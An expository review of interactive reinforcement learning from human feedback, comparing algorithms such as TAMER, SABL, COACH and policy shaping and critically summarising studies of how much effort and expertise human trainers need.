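To test the algorithms, Loftin and colleagues had people train a virtual dog to chase rats out of a cornfield. A rat came from one of twelve points every two seconds, and the dog could run in four directions. In the first study, SABL learned the right response to all twelve points in 53% of sessions, compared with 17% for an algorithm that ignored silence, as TAMER does, and 19% for one that counted silence as zero, as Cobot did. In the second study, with trainers from dog-training forums, I-SABL succeeded in 50% of sessions and SABL in 23%. Only 71 of the 126 people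 who took part in the first study finished training at least one dog.

Of the trainers they classified, 125 were reward-focused, 93 balanced, 6 punishment-focused and 3 inactive. These total 227, but only 169 people took part, so these may be counts of training sessions. In this task, silence was therefore more often a sign of disapproval than of approval, the reverse of the assumption that worked best for Pac-Man. Assuming that silence means the same thing for every trainer is a considerable risk, because in simulations of a larger task, SABL usually failed to learn at all when it mistook a reward-focused trainer for a punishment-focused one, or vice versa.

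### Better than before

TAMER, Advise and SABL all assume that a trainer's response to an action doesn't depend on how the agent usually behaves. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) tested this assumption in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* with people recruited online. Participants trained a virtual dog to reach a yellow square as fast as possible without stepping on green ones. The experimenters told each person that the dog was already "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task. A bad dog walked straight through the green squares, an alright dog took a detour around them, and a good dog took the shortest permitted route.

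Each trainer watched three runs. In the first two, the dog behaved as described. In the third, every dog took the detour, so all the trainers saw the same first step from the same square. They rated that step on a slider from −50 (an electric shock) to 50 (praise and treats).

| Earlier behaviour | Average response to the same step |
| --- | --- |
| Bad | +9.8 |
| Alright | −18.3 |
| Good | −10.8 |

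Trainers tended to reward the step when it improved on what the dog had done before, and to punish it otherwise. The "bad" group differed significantly from each of the others, and no fixed label for the step could explain all three averages. However, telling people the dog's level beforehand may have encouraged them to make the comparison.

MacGlashan and colleagues propose that feedback approximates the *advantage* of an action, which is how much better it is than what the current policy would do on average:

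A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Q is the action value, as before, and V is the average of the action values in that state, weighted by how often the policy chooses each action. Suppose walking through the green squares is worth 0, the detour 5 and the shortest route 10. If the dog nearly always walks through the green squares, V is about 0 and the detour has an advantage of about 5. Once the dog nearly always takes the shortest route, V is about 10 and the detour's advantage is about −5.

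The advantage of a good action also shrinks as the agent adopts it. If the dog takes the shortest route nine times in ten and walks through the green squares otherwise, V is 9 and the shortest route has an advantage of 1. Once the dog always takes the shortest route, the advantage is 0. A trainer whose feedback follows the advantage will gradually stop praising the dog, as many trainers do.

The dog experiment only partly supports this proposal. An alright dog that takes the detour again is doing what it always does, so the advantage should be about zero. Yet participants in this group gave the most negative responses, perhaps to punish the dog for failing to improve. People seem to take past behaviour into account, but not always by subtracting it.

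### Putting the trainer in the critic's place

COACH adapts a standard design called *actor-critic*, which has two parts. The actor is the policy, and the critic is a second program that estimates from environmental reward whether each action turned out better or worse than expected. The actor then makes actions that did better more likely. COACH removes the critic and uses the trainer's feedback f instead:

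change in θ = α × f × ∇π(s, a) ÷ π(s, a)

Here θ is the set of adjustable numbers in the policy, α is the step size, π(s, a) is the probability of the action the agent took, and ∇π(s, a) is the change in θ that raises this probability fastest. Dividing by π(s, a) compensates for the extra feedback that likely actions get because the agent takes them more often.

Suppose an agent uses a softmax over preference scores to choose between two equally likely actions, and α is 0.5. An approval of +1 raises the probability of the action it took from 50% to 62%, and a disapproval of −1 lowers it to 38%. With no feedback, f is 0 and the probabilities stay the same.

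If the trainer's feedback equals the advantage on average, these updates improve the agent's expected return until it reaches a *local optimum*, a policy that no small change can improve. The trainer can't see the agent's probabilities, so she has to estimate its current policy by watching it.

MacGlashan and colleagues tested COACH on a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot with a camera, which chose among five actions every 33 milliseconds. The trainer, one of the researchers, used a game controller to send +1, −1 or +4. To allow for the trainer's reaction time, the program applied each signal to the action from 0.2 seconds earlier and, with decreasing strength, to earlier actions. For +1 and −1, the strength halved about every half second. For +4, it took nearly four minutes to halve, so one press could reward everything the robot had done since training began.

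The robot learned five behaviours, each in less than two minutes:

- approaching a pink ball when it was far away and backing off when it was near
- hiding from the ball
- following the ball
- going back and forth between the ball and an orange-topped cylinder
- going to the cylinder

For the last one, the trainer borrowed a method called lure training. The trainer first taught the robot to follow the ball, then used the ball to lead it to the cylinder, and finally pressed +4. The robot then went to the cylinder without the ball.

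TAMER learned the first three behaviours but not the last two, and it tended to forget earlier lessons. The comparison has no scores, and its only trainer had helped design COACH and used techniques that suit it. It is decent evidence that COACH can control a real robot, but weak evidence that other people would get better results with COACH than with TAMER.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (Arumugam, Lee and colleagues, 2019) replaced the hand-built image features with a neural network. This version, Deep COACH, learned to walk to a gold block and to patrol a room in Minecraft from fewer than 100 feedback signals, in 10 to 15 minutes. The trainers were again two of the researchers. Deep TAMER also learned to reach the block, but it needed more feedback before its behaviour changed, and in some patrol sessions it lost the behaviour it had learned and never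 recovered it. The original COACH, given the same compressed images, sometimes came to favour one action so strongly that no amount of feedback could change its behaviour.

### When the trainer stops praising

A trainer who stops praising an action the agent has mastered is a useful test of all these methods, because they treat her silence differently. Suppose she gives an action +1 ten times, then watches in silence as the agent repeats it.

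If the trainer stops praising a good action, a reward maximiser that counts silence as zero will eventually abandon it. Each silent repetition lowers the action's estimated value, until an alternative she approved of just once looks better. She then has to praise the first action again, so in effect she has to keep praising good behaviour indefinitely to maintain it.

TAMER skips the update when there is no feedback, so its prediction and the agent's behavior stay the same. However, a reward weaker than earlier ones can still make the agent abandon a correct action. MacGlashan and colleagues taught the TurtleBot to stay still when it saw the ball, using many rapid presses that added up to a large reward, and to drive forward when it saw only the cylinder. When they showed it both objects, it correctly stayed still. They rewarded it with a single press, and it drove forward because the small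 reward had lowered the prediction for staying still below the prediction for moving.

With policy shaping, ten approvals at a consistency of 0.8 put the odds that the action is right at about a million to one. Silence doesn't change those odds, and another approval, however weak, can only raise them. SABL is riskier here if it assumes the trainer is reward-focused. With the values above, each approval multiplies the odds by 19 and each silence divides them by about 6, so 17 silences outweigh ten approvals. I-SABL could avoid this by revising its estimate of the trainer's habits, but it assumes those habits stay the same throughout, and this trainer's have changed.

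COACH also leaves the policy unchanged when the trainer is silent, and it is the only one of these methods whose theory predicts her silence. The published version of *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* describes this as giving zero feedback a meaning that "combats forgetting". A single weak approval makes the action more likely, so the TurtleBot's mistake doesn't occur.

COACH's advantage over policy shaping is smaller when the trainer raises her standards. Suppose she approves of a mediocre action ten times because it is an improvement, and later starts to disapprove of it. Under policy shaping, it takes eleven disapprovals for the action to be rated more likely wrong than right. Ten approvals took the simple COACH agent above from 50% to 91%, and it takes twelve disapprovals to bring it back below 50%. COACH allows for changing standards in principle, but its basic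 update doesn't respond to them any faster than policy shaping does.

### Matching the algorithm to the feedback

In *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021) asked which algorithms still work if the trainer gives a different kind of feedback than the designer expected. They considered three kinds. With *reward feedback*, the trainer reports the immediate reward for each step. With *policy feedback*, she gives 1 if the action matches the policy she has in mind and 0 if it doesn't. With *advantage feedback*, she compares the action with the agent's current policy.

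The original COACH can settle on the wrong policy under the first two kinds of feedback, because its updates don't discount later feedback. Shah and colleagues give an example in which going right earns a reward of 10 immediately, while going left earns 4 and then 10. Left is better only if the discount factor is above 0.6, but COACH goes left regardless, as if the discount factor were 1. Their variant, E-COACH (for "episodic"), multiplies feedback at step t by γᵗ and credits it equally to every earlier action in the episode. They prove that E-COACH converges under all three kinds of feedback, but not necessarily to the best policy. Under reward feedback, for example, it may reach only a local optimum or another point where the updates stop changing the policy.

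They also ran E-COACH, TAMER and Q-learning in a simulated grid of 100 cells, with ten agents per condition and 150 episodes each.

| Feedback | E-COACH | TAMER | Q-learning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reward | Learned the task | Did poorly | Learned the task |
| Policy | Learned the task | Learned the task | Learned the task |
| Advantage | Learned the task | Had difficulty | Learned the task, but without a proof that it always will |

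TAMER's failure under reward feedback is unsurprising, since it chooses actions based only on the next response and relies on the trainer to think ahead. Its difficulty with advantage feedback is less certain because, as Shah and colleagues point out, MacGlashan and colleagues found that TAMER did well with such feedback in another simulation.

On these results, E-COACH looks like the safest choice for a designer who doesn't know how people will respond, but the feedback came from a program that responded consistently after every action. E-COACH also makes the same updates, on average, as REINFORCE, a standard algorithm for maximising total reward, so it can have the same problem with positive circuits. The proof for policy feedback avoids this problem by assuming that an agent following the right policy collects 1 + γ + γ² + … for ever. If the approvals stop at the goal, as they do in an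 episodic task, the assumption fails, and stepping back and forth can again earn more than reaching the goal.

The choice therefore depends on what trainers are likely to do. If they mostly mark actions as right or wrong, TAMER is reasonable, as is policy shaping if the task also has a reward function. Neither method adds up approval or unlearns an action when the trainer is silent. TAMER's weakness under reward feedback matters less in practice because people seldom give such feedback, as Ho and colleagues found. If trainers compare the agent with its own past behaviour, COACH is a better match, as long as its memory of past actions is short enough to keep it from learning to maximize total approval. If many trainers praise right actions and ignore wrong ones, I-SABL can learn from their silence, which the other methods don't use.

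Zhang, Torabi and colleagues (2021) likewise conclude in *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* that convergence depends critically on whether the feedback matches the algorithm's assumption. They add that the kind of feedback can vary with the task, the trainer and the instructions, and suggest methods that infer it during training. I-SABL infers what a trainer's silence means, but not whether the feedback is a label or a comparison. An experiment in which ordinary trainers each taught agents of every type would give better evidence than the grid world.

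Newer systems still build on policy shaping. *Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) extends Advise to learn from crowds, keeping the right-or-wrong labels and the consistency C. Fixed labels may suit a crowd better than a single trainer, because a crowd member who judges only a few actions has little past behaviour to compare them with.

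## Does approving take less mental effort than demonstrating?

All of these algorithms need a trainer who keeps watching and responding, so it matters how tiring that is. Knox and Stone expected it to be easier than demonstrating, because judging a performance should take less thought than giving one. Later studies only partly support this expectation, and their results vary with what the trainer judges, which controls she would use to demonstrate, and how researchers measure effort.

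### How researchers measure effort

One way to measure mental effort is to give the person a simple second task alongside the main one, such as pressing a key whenever a circle changes colour. Working memory is limited, so if the main task takes up more of it, she should react to the circle more slowly. The result doesn't depend on her opinion of the task. But she may also react slowly because her eyes or fingers are busy, even if she isn't thinking hard.

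On the nine-point Paas scale, which Fred Paas introduced in 1992, people who have finished a task rate how much mental effort it took.

The NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), which Kharyal and colleagues gave their raters, covers physical demand and frustration as well as mental effort. Researchers often report the unweighted average of its six answers, called the Raw TLX. This average can hide a trade-off, since one method may take less mental effort but more physical effort than another. Many teams also drop questions or change the scale, so comparing scores from different studies is of little use.

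### Thumbs up against demonstrations

Koppol, Admoni and Simmons (2021) make the most direct comparison in *Interaction Considerations in Learning from Humans*. They recruited 150 people online and kept the data from 144. Half worked on a lunar lander, a simulated spacecraft that has to land upright between two flags, and half wrote or judged one-word captions for photographs. Each person tried four ways of teaching, in an order that varied between people, and answered five questions with each.

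| Name in the paper | Lunar lander | Captions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Showing | Fly the lander with the keyboard | Type a caption |
| Categorizing | Give a recorded flight a thumbs-up or thumbs-down | Give a caption a thumbs-up or thumbs-down |
| Sorting | Choose the better of two flights | Choose the better of two captions |
| Evaluating | Mark the best part of a flight with a slider | Mark the parts of the photograph that best justify a caption |

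Approval and disapproval come under what the paper calls "Categorizing", which did well. The abstract reports that "Evaluating" was the most demanding and least usable method, but "Evaluating" there means picking out the good part of a flight or picture.

Koppol and colleagues had people press a key whenever a circle turned pink, and afterwards asked them to rate their mental effort on the Paas scale and their frustration on the NASA-TLX. They also recorded how long each answer took and how confident people were in it. The results for thumbs-up or thumbs-down feedback were close to those for demonstrations.

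| Measure | Lunar lander | Captions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reaction to the circle | Slower when demonstrating | No significant difference reported |
| Felt mental effort | No significant difference reported | No significant difference reported |
| Time per answer | No significant difference reported | Demonstrating slower, but only with outliers removed |
| Confidence in each answer | No significant difference reported | Higher when demonstrating |
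| Frustration | No significant difference reported | No significant difference reported |
| Place in people's ranking of the four methods | Demonstrating first, thumbs third | Thumbs first, demonstrating third |

Only the first row supports the claim about cognitive load, and only for the lander. Even there, the slower reactions have another possible explanation. Someone flying the lander has to watch it and keep her fingers on the controls, while someone judging a recording can glance at the circle without risking a crash. Participants didn't report that flying took significantly more effort, and they ranked flying first.

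The two measures of effort also gave conflicting results for captions. People felt that marking parts of the photograph took the most effort of the four methods, but they reacted fastest to the circle while doing it. Koppol and colleagues suggest that people spent longer on these questions and so had more chances to respond to the circle. If time on the main task can distort reaction times that much, there is reason for some caution about a modest difference in the lander task too.

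Demonstrating was among the easiest methods, although the researchers had expected methods with more possible responses to be harder. A person who chooses among four actions at each of ten steps can produce 4¹⁰ different demonstrations, more than a million, while a person giving a thumbs-up or thumbs-down has two choices. The researchers' explanation is that people don't consider every possible flight before choosing one, just as they don't consider every word they know before choosing a word. Knox and Stone's intuition may have rested on a similar count. Demonstrating requires more output, but a person who knows roughly what to do can produce much of it without deliberating.

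Comparing two flights did feel like more effort than rating one thumbs up or down, which fits White and colleagues' finding that people considered ratings less demanding than pairwise preferences. So the evidence that approving takes less effort is stronger when it is measured against comparing than against demonstrating.

Koppol and colleagues deliberately chose simple versions of both approving and demonstrating, so demonstrating needed only four keys. They also ensured that half the recorded flights succeeded and half failed, which should have made many verdicts easy. A trainer using TAMER has a harder job than these participants, because she has to judge single actions while the agent keeps moving and decide when to respond.

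Koppol and colleagues did not train any agents on the answers. A person could find approving and demonstrating equally easy and still produce much better training data by approving, for instance if she kept crashing the lander but could recognise a good landing.

### Naming the next action

Telling an agent what to do next falls between approving and demonstrating. *Human Engagement Providing Evaluative and Informative Advice for Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (Bignold, Cruz and colleagues, 2020) compared it with approval in Mountain Car. The twenty trainers were university students with no experience of machine learning. Ten pressed keys to approve or disapprove of the car's last action. The other ten pressed keys to tell the car to accelerate left or right next, which it then did, so a student who named an action at every step would in effect be driving. If a student pressed nothing,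 the car chose its own action.

The students had half a second to respond at each step, though they could lengthen or shorten this. They had already heard how to solve the task. Each student trained one car for one episode and stopped when the car seemed to have learned or when they grew tired of helping.

The students who named actions helped on more than twice as many steps, and their advice was almost twice as accurate. They also helped on a larger share of the available steps and felt that the car followed their advice better. But Bignold and colleagues counted a result as significant if its p-value was at most 0.1146, instead of the usual 0.05. They justify this by the small number of participants, but 0.1146 is also the p-value for how well the car seemed to follow advice, the weakest difference they call significant. At the usual threshold, neither that difference nor the one in the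 share of steps (p = 0.11) is significant, while the differences in the number of steps (p = 0.037) and in accuracy (p = 2 × 10⁻¹¹) still are.

The gap in accuracy is too large to be chance, but timing may explain most of it. Suppose the car is rolling to the right, so accelerating right is the best action for many steps in a row. A student who says "right" one step late is still correct, but if she approves of "right" one step late, her approval may be credited to the "left" that an untrained car has just tried. Bignold and colleagues propose this explanation, and found that late instructions went wrong mainly in the middle of the valley, where the best action changes. A program that spread the credit over several recent actions, as TAMER does, might have made better use of the same approvals.

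They also suggest that naming actions required less thought. The students knew a rule for which way to accelerate, so they only had to watch the car and apply the rule. To approve or disapprove, they also had to notice what the car had just done and compare it with the rule. Knox and Stone's argument that judging is easier than choosing holds if a person can recognise a good result without knowing how to get it, but someone who already knows the right action needs an extra step to judge.

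Bignold and colleagues had assumed the opposite in their review of earlier work, writing that evaluating an action takes less human effort than working out which one to recommend. They didn't ask the students how much effort either took. Their closest question was whether the students were content with the time they had spent, and most in both groups were. People may also help for longer because the work is easy, or because they can see it having an effect.

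One result slightly favoured approval. Before training began, the students who were going to approve and disapprove said they understood the task better than the others did (p = 0.054), although both groups had received the same explanation. Bignold and colleagues take this as a sign that approval is easier to understand as a way of teaching. The difference had disappeared by the end.

They didn't compare how well the agents learned, saying that Griffith and colleagues had already shown that naming actions works better. But Griffith and colleagues tested Advise, an algorithm that learns from right-or-wrong labels. Their experiments compared different ways of using the same approvals, so they can't show whether an agent learns more from approval or from instructions.

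### An agent that won't listen

*Newtonian Action Advice* (Krening and Feigh, 2019) deals with frustration, which can make people give up even when the task takes little thought. In the study, 24 people aged 18 to 62 trained two agents by voice in a grid-like game. The agent had to find an injured person and take him to the exit without walking into radiation. None of the trainers was an expert in machine learning. They included a piano teacher, a lawyer and a Marine veteran, according to an earlier version of the paper (Krening, 2018).

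One agent used policy shaping to learn from spoken praise and criticism. People could use any words they liked, such as "That's great" or "That is a bad idea", and software trained on film reviews classified them as positive or negative. The other agent accepted only the commands "up", "down", "left" and "right". It immediately moved in the direction given, kept going that way for several steps, and did so again whenever it returned to the same place. Half the people started with the first agent and half with the second. They stopped training an agent when it did what they wanted or when they had had enough.

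People found the agent that learned from criticism and praise significantly more frustrating than the one that learned from directions (p = 0.0046). They also thought it was less intelligent, slower to respond and harder to understand. They spent longer training it, and it earned less reward. Krening and Feigh infer that the two agents took equal effort to train, because the number of things people said to each did not differ significantly (p = 0.26). This inference is too strong, because 24 people may be too few to reveal a difference, and thinking of a judgement may not take the same effort as thinking of a direction.

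The slides for the talk *The Human Experience in Interactive Machine Learning* (Feigh and Krening, 2018) include some of the trainers' explanations. One felt "powerless to direct future actions", especially when the agent was about to jump into the radioactive pit. Another didn't understand how the agent would use the criticism, and a third wanted to give more complex advice. The first complaint applies to any method based on approval, because the trainer can't disapprove of a mistake until the agent has made it.

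The second complaint may have more to do with the algorithm. In a follow-up, Feigh and Krening had 24 people train four agents that all took the same spoken directions and used the same learning method. They differed only in how they obeyed:

- for one step
- for five steps
- for five steps after a delay of two seconds
- for five steps, but with a random choice about whether to obey

The agent that reliably followed each direction for five steps caused the least frustration, and the one with the delay caused the most. So an agent's response to a signal can change how people feel about teaching, even if the signal stays the same. Feigh and Krening describe the agent that obeyed at random as similar to policy shaping, which also shifts probabilities instead of obeying outright. Some of the frustration in the first study may therefore have come from policy shaping, and an algorithm that visibly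 reacted to each approval might have caused less.

In *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Arzate Cruz and Igarashi also say that action advice frustrates people less because it affects the agent immediately. They cite earlier studies showing that people enjoy demonstrating how agents should behave.

### Watching and steering

*Towards Reinforcement Learning from Neural Feedback* (Santaniello, Russell and colleagues, 2025) used functional near-infrared spectroscopy (fNIRS), in which a headband shines infrared light through the forehead to track blood flow in the front of the brain. Other researchers often use fNIRS to monitor workload, and it might offer a way to measure mental effort without asking people about it. This study instead tested whether the signal can be used to tell how well an agent is doing, so that the agent could one day learn from a person who only watches.

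The 25 participants worked with a lunar lander, the video game *Flappy Bird* and a simulated robot arm. In some sessions they watched an agent that started well and later began to fail, and thought about how it was performing. In others they controlled the lander or the bird with a keyboard, or the arm with an Xbox controller. Each session lasted two to five minutes, and each person did three or four of the six combinations of task and role. They rated the workload of each on the NASA-TLX.

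Controlling the agent scored higher than watching it on nearly every question, and controlling the lander scored particularly high. This is the clearest result in favour of the original expectation, but it comes from the questionnaire, and Santaniello and colleagues don't report a statistical test of the difference. The brain signal provides no further evidence, because they used it only to classify the agent's performance.

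The people who watched also had less to do than a trainer. They pressed no keys, so they never had to decide whether they approved or respond in time for the program to match their response to the right action. Everyone did the watching sessions first, so tiredness could have raised the scores for controlling. The result shows how light the work could be if a program could read approval from the brain, which is still some way off. Programs trained on several people's brain signals could tell good performance from bad moderately well for those people, but mostly did no better than chance on someone new.

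In the lander study by Koppol and colleagues, participants reported no significant difference in effort between flying the lander and giving a thumbs up or down. This and the result above could both be true if reaching a verdict takes effort that watching does not. The two studies can't establish that together, though, because they used different questions, and one had people judge short recordings while attending to a coloured circle.

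Low effort also has a drawback, because it can bore the trainer. Participants described watching the lander and the bird as "boring", and Santaniello and colleagues suspect that boredom weakened the signals they recorded. A bored trainer may also respond less, which matters for a method that relies on her attention throughout the session.

### Better controls make demonstrating easier

The effort of demonstrating depends heavily on the controls. *DexDirect* (Kim, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways to control the same robot, an arm with a many-jointed hand. With the team's own system, also called DexDirect, the person pulls the arm by a handle with her left hand, while the motors cancel out the arm's weight. The robot's hand copies the finger movements of her right hand, which a webcam tracks. With TeleDex, the arm follows the movements of a smartphone. With AnyTeleop, whose arm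 controls the team rebuilt, the arm follows the person's hand on camera.

Ten people who had never used any of the three tried them all, in varying order. The five tasks were removing a block from a Jenga tower, unplugging a USB connector, turning a platform to reach a cube and move it, wiping a whiteboard, and typing a short word. People had one minute to practise each task, then two minutes (three for Jenga) to complete it as often as they could.

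| | DexDirect | TeleDex | AnyTeleop |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Overall workload (Raw TLX) | 2.01 | 3.08 | 3.81 |
| Physical demand | 3.23 | 2.72 | 2.62 |
| Successful demonstrations, all participants | 481 | 151 | 28 |

Both differences in overall workload are significant. Mental demand fell from 3.19 with TeleDex to 1.77 with DexDirect, and frustration fell from 2.79 to 1.47. Physical demand rose because people had to move a real arm, but not enough to offset these reductions. Kim and colleagues attribute the lower mental demand to people no longer having to translate their own movements into the robot's. With the other two systems, a person has to work out how moving their hand will move the arm, wait for the arm to follow, and correct it by eye.

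An independent comparison found much the same. Vanc, Behrens and colleagues (2026), in *How Should We Teach Robots?*, had eight people teach a robot arm to pick up a peg, touch a point with a probe, and wrap a cable. They did each task by guiding the arm directly, with a joystick, and with hand gestures. On a scale from 1 to 7, they put mental demand at 1.71 for guiding the arm, 3.86 for the joystick and 3.71 for gestures. Wrapping the cable took about 24 seconds by direct guidance and more than a minute with either of the others. (The averages are all multiples of one seventh, so probably only seven of the eight answered.)

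The joystick did better than direct guidance on some measures. It had the lowest physical demand, and when the robot replayed the recorded movements, it picked up the peg in 99% of attempts using joystick demonstrations and 88% using direct guidance. Vanc and colleagues point out that the peg mostly needed a simple grasp from above. On the other two tasks, where the angle of the gripper mattered more, direct guidance gave the best results. But direct guidance requires a robot that is safe to touch and a person strong enough to move it.

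In both studies, changing the controls roughly halved the mental demand of demonstrating on the same robot and tasks. Neither study tested approval, so they can't show whether it takes more or less effort than demonstrating with the best interface. But they do show that a comparison made with one set of controls may not hold for another. Approving might take less effort than demonstrating with a joystick but more than demonstrating with a handle. Someone who has only a keyboard to control a many-jointed arm might save much more effort by approving instead of demonstrating than either study's participants would.

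### One signal or a whole training session

Training an agent by approval could be hard even if each approval is easy, because the trainer may have to give many more verdicts than demonstrations. If the agent with eight possible actions, one of them right, tries each in turn until the trainer approves, she gives an average of (1 + 2 + … + 8) ÷ 8 = 4.5 verdicts. Naming the right action takes one signal. Approving therefore saves effort only if a verdict takes less than about 22% as much effort as naming the action. With two possible actions, the average is 1.5 verdicts and the limit is about 67%.

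This calculation is less neat for real agents, which carry lessons from one state to another and may need several signals to learn from either method. The trainer also has to watch the agent between her responses. Krening, Harrison and colleagues (2016) count this watching as part of the total effort when they argue that explaining something in a few sentences is less work than demonstrating every situation or monitoring an agent to criticise it.

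Koppol and colleagues measured effort over five answers at a time, which is close to measuring effort per signal. This leaves out how much information each signal carries. A demonstrated flight records an action at every moment, while a thumbs-up or thumbs-down gives at most one bit about the whole flight. Since people reported similar effort for both, the demonstrations probably gave more information for the effort, at least when they came from people who could land.

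Krening and Feigh came closer to measuring the total effort. Their participants trained two working agents, one by giving directions and the other by approving and disapproving. They spent less time training the one that took directions, and it performed better. But participants could stop whenever they wanted, so the two agents did not reach the same standard, and the questionnaire asked about frustration instead of mental effort. Giving directions is also not quite the same as demonstrating the whole task.

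Part of that agent's advantage came from following each signal for several steps. In one of Krening and Feigh's simulations, it followed each direction for five steps, so it could complete the task in ten steps with two words, "down" and "right". An agent that forgot each word after one step would have needed ten words. In another simulation, policy shaping with feedback on 98% of steps learned more slowly than this agent did with directions on 20%. A simulated trainer doesn't get tired, so these tests can compare the number of signals but not the effort each one takes.

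Kim and colleagues measured how many successful demonstrations each participant produced in 11 minutes of timed work with each interface. Across all participants, people produced one about every 14 seconds with DexDirect, every 44 seconds with TeleDex, and every four minutes with AnyTeleop. DexDirect, which had the lowest workload, therefore also gave the most data, and its advantage per demonstration was far larger than the workload scores suggest.

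Afterwards, one operator gave 200 demonstrations of moving a cube onto a box, and a robot that learned from them succeeded in 18 of 20 attempts. If each demonstration took the eight seconds that participants needed to turn the platform and move the cube, the operator spent just under half an hour handling the arm, plus the time to reset the scene. Deep TAMER's trainers typically gave about 1,000 responses in 15 minutes to teach an agent to bowl. The tasks are too different to say which trainer had the easier job, and Kim and colleagues measured workload only in the short user study, not for this operator.

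## How much does the trainer need to know?

Knox and colleagues also expected feedback to require less task expertise than demonstration. For example, a passenger can tell a smooth landing from a rough one without being able to fly. Taylor (2023) concludes in *Reinforcement Learning Requires Human-in-the-Loop Framing and Approaches* that an agent should ask a pilot for demonstrations, and a layperson for either approval and disapproval or preferences.

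But "expertise" covers several things, and the two methods don't need them equally.

| What the trainer may need | To demonstrate | To give feedback |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Skill at the controls | As much as the task demands | Enough to press two keys in time |
| Knowledge of what each action causes | Yes, because she chooses before seeing the effect | Less, if the effect appears before she responds |
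| Knowledge of which outcomes are good | Yes, though she can learn by trying | Yes, and she has to learn by watching |
| Knowledge of how the agent learns | Some, so that her examples cover what the agent will face | More, since the agent may misread praise or silence |

The argument that judging is easier rests on the second row. The value of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the situation it leads to:

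Q(s, a) = r + γV(s′)

To choose well, a demonstrator has to predict the next state, s′, for each available action and know how promising each state is. Someone judging an action afterward can see s′, so she only needs to know how promising it is.

That can still be hard. In Mountain Car, a trainer who doesn't know that the car has to rock back and forth will see it moving away from the goal and disapprove. She would recognise success if the car reached the goal, but a TAMER agent needs her verdict within a second or so of each action. (Someone judging a written answer she can't check has a similar problem.)

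### Sixteen students and two tasks

For their 2011 pilot study, Knox and colleagues recruited 16 undergraduates from a first-semester computer science course, none of them familiar with reinforcement learning. Each student taught two tasks by both demonstration and feedback. The first was Cart Pole, in which a cart moves left or right to keep a pole upright, and the second was Mountain Car. To demonstrate, the students steered with "J" and "L" and could press "K" to let the car coast. To give feedback, they pressed "/" to reward and "Z" to punish. They had a practice session with each method before the session that counted.

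Both kinds of agent worked by looking up the most similar situations on record. After each episode, Knox and colleagues froze the agent's policy and tested it on 1,000 further episodes. Demonstration did better on both tasks, in these tests and during teaching. The sample was small, so the researchers didn't test for statistical significance.

The order of the methods seemed to matter a great deal. When Knox and colleagues compared only the sessions in which each method came second, the difference almost disappeared. But a simulated coin toss had decided the order, and the split was very uneven.

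| Order | Students in Cart Pole | Students in Mountain Car |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Feedback first, then demonstration | 14 | 9 |
| Demonstration first, then feedback | 2 | 4 |

(Three students didn't finish teaching Mountain Car, so the study left out their data for that task.)

In Cart Pole, then, the comparison is between feedback from two students and demonstrations from fourteen. Demonstrations were also much worse when they came second, which is unexpected if practice helps. A simpler explanation is that the two students who demonstrated first were unusually good at the task, which would have raised the averages for demonstrating first and for giving feedback second.

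The Mountain Car result is more plausibly an effect of learning, although it depends on only four students. The printed instructions explained the goal and the keys but not the trick of rocking back and forth. Students who drove the car first could discover the trick and then recognise it when the agent happened to do it. Those who gave feedback first had to work it out by watching an agent that hadn't learned it yet.

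After 11 students had finished, Knox and colleagues began telling the rest to give feedback often. These later students' feedback-trained agents did better, but so did the agents they trained by demonstration, which the advice didn't concern. The last five students may simply have been better teachers. Knox and colleagues also compared the students with the Mountain Car trainers of 2009, who had prepared more thoroughly and had heard each other's high scores. The 2009 trainers' cars drove much better during training than the students' cars did, and almost as well as the students themselves drove.

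Knox and colleagues tentatively concluded that trainers need more preparation to give feedback than to demonstrate. Demonstrating felt like playing a video game, while the feedback keys were a "simple but alien interface". They also suspected that a beginner works out a good strategy more easily by controlling the agent than by giving it feedback. They advised that a trainer should either be able to perform a new task or see someone perform it well before teaching it by feedback.

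This seems to contradict their expectation that giving feedback takes less expertise. They reconciled the two by suggesting that feedback mainly spares the trainer from having to predict what each action will do. In these two tasks, the effects of the actions are easy to learn (pushing left moves the cart left), so this helped the trainers very little.

The explanation is reasonable, but Knox and colleagues arrived at it after seeing the results. Testing it would require a task in which the controls behave unpredictably and anyone can recognise a good outcome. Their advice weakens the practical case for feedback, since a trainer who can perform the task can often demonstrate it instead. Feedback would then be most useful to people who have watched the task done well but can't do it.

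Feedback was expected to have the advantage that the trainer can see what the agent has learned, and the results partly support this. In Mountain Car, agents trained with demonstrations consistently did worse than the demonstrations, while agents trained with feedback did about as well in the tests as they had during training. In Cart Pole, the gap between training and test performance was similar in size for both methods, but the agents trained with feedback did better in the tests than they had during training.

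### Catching toy bugs with a robot

*A Practical Comparison of Three Robot Learning from Demonstration Algorithm* (Suay, Toris and Chernova, 2012) reports a larger comparison, which Suay (2016) describes in detail in a thesis. In it, 31 people taught Nao, a humanoid robot, to clear crawling toy bugs off a table. Suay describes them as non-experts, although six called themselves expert roboticists. Fourteen called themselves novices, and 11 had no background in robotics.

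The robot could already do three things. It could pick up a bug from a marked spot with a magnet, sweep a bug towards that spot, or wait. It had to learn which to do depending on where the nearest bug was. Participants spent ten minutes on each of three methods, in an order that varied between people:

- Interactive Reinforcement Learning, in which they rewarded or punished the robot's last action and could narrow down its choices for the next one
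- Behavior Networks, in which they moved the robot's body through the task
- Confidence-Based Autonomy, in which the robot asked for help when it was unsure and they picked the right action from a list, or corrected an earlier one

People taught the task best with Confidence-Based Autonomy. They used the approval method much as its designers had assumed, though, rewarding most correct actions, punishing most wrong ones and using guidance to narrow the choices. Suay concludes that the approval method had high potential but learned too slowly to be very usable.

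The slowness is unsurprising. The program divided the camera image into 100 cells and learned about each one separately, so with three actions it had 300 combinations to learn about. A pick-up took about nine seconds, a sweep about five, and a wait one. If the robot chose them equally often, it could perform at most 120 actions in ten minutes, so even a perfect trainer could not have responded to half of the combinations.

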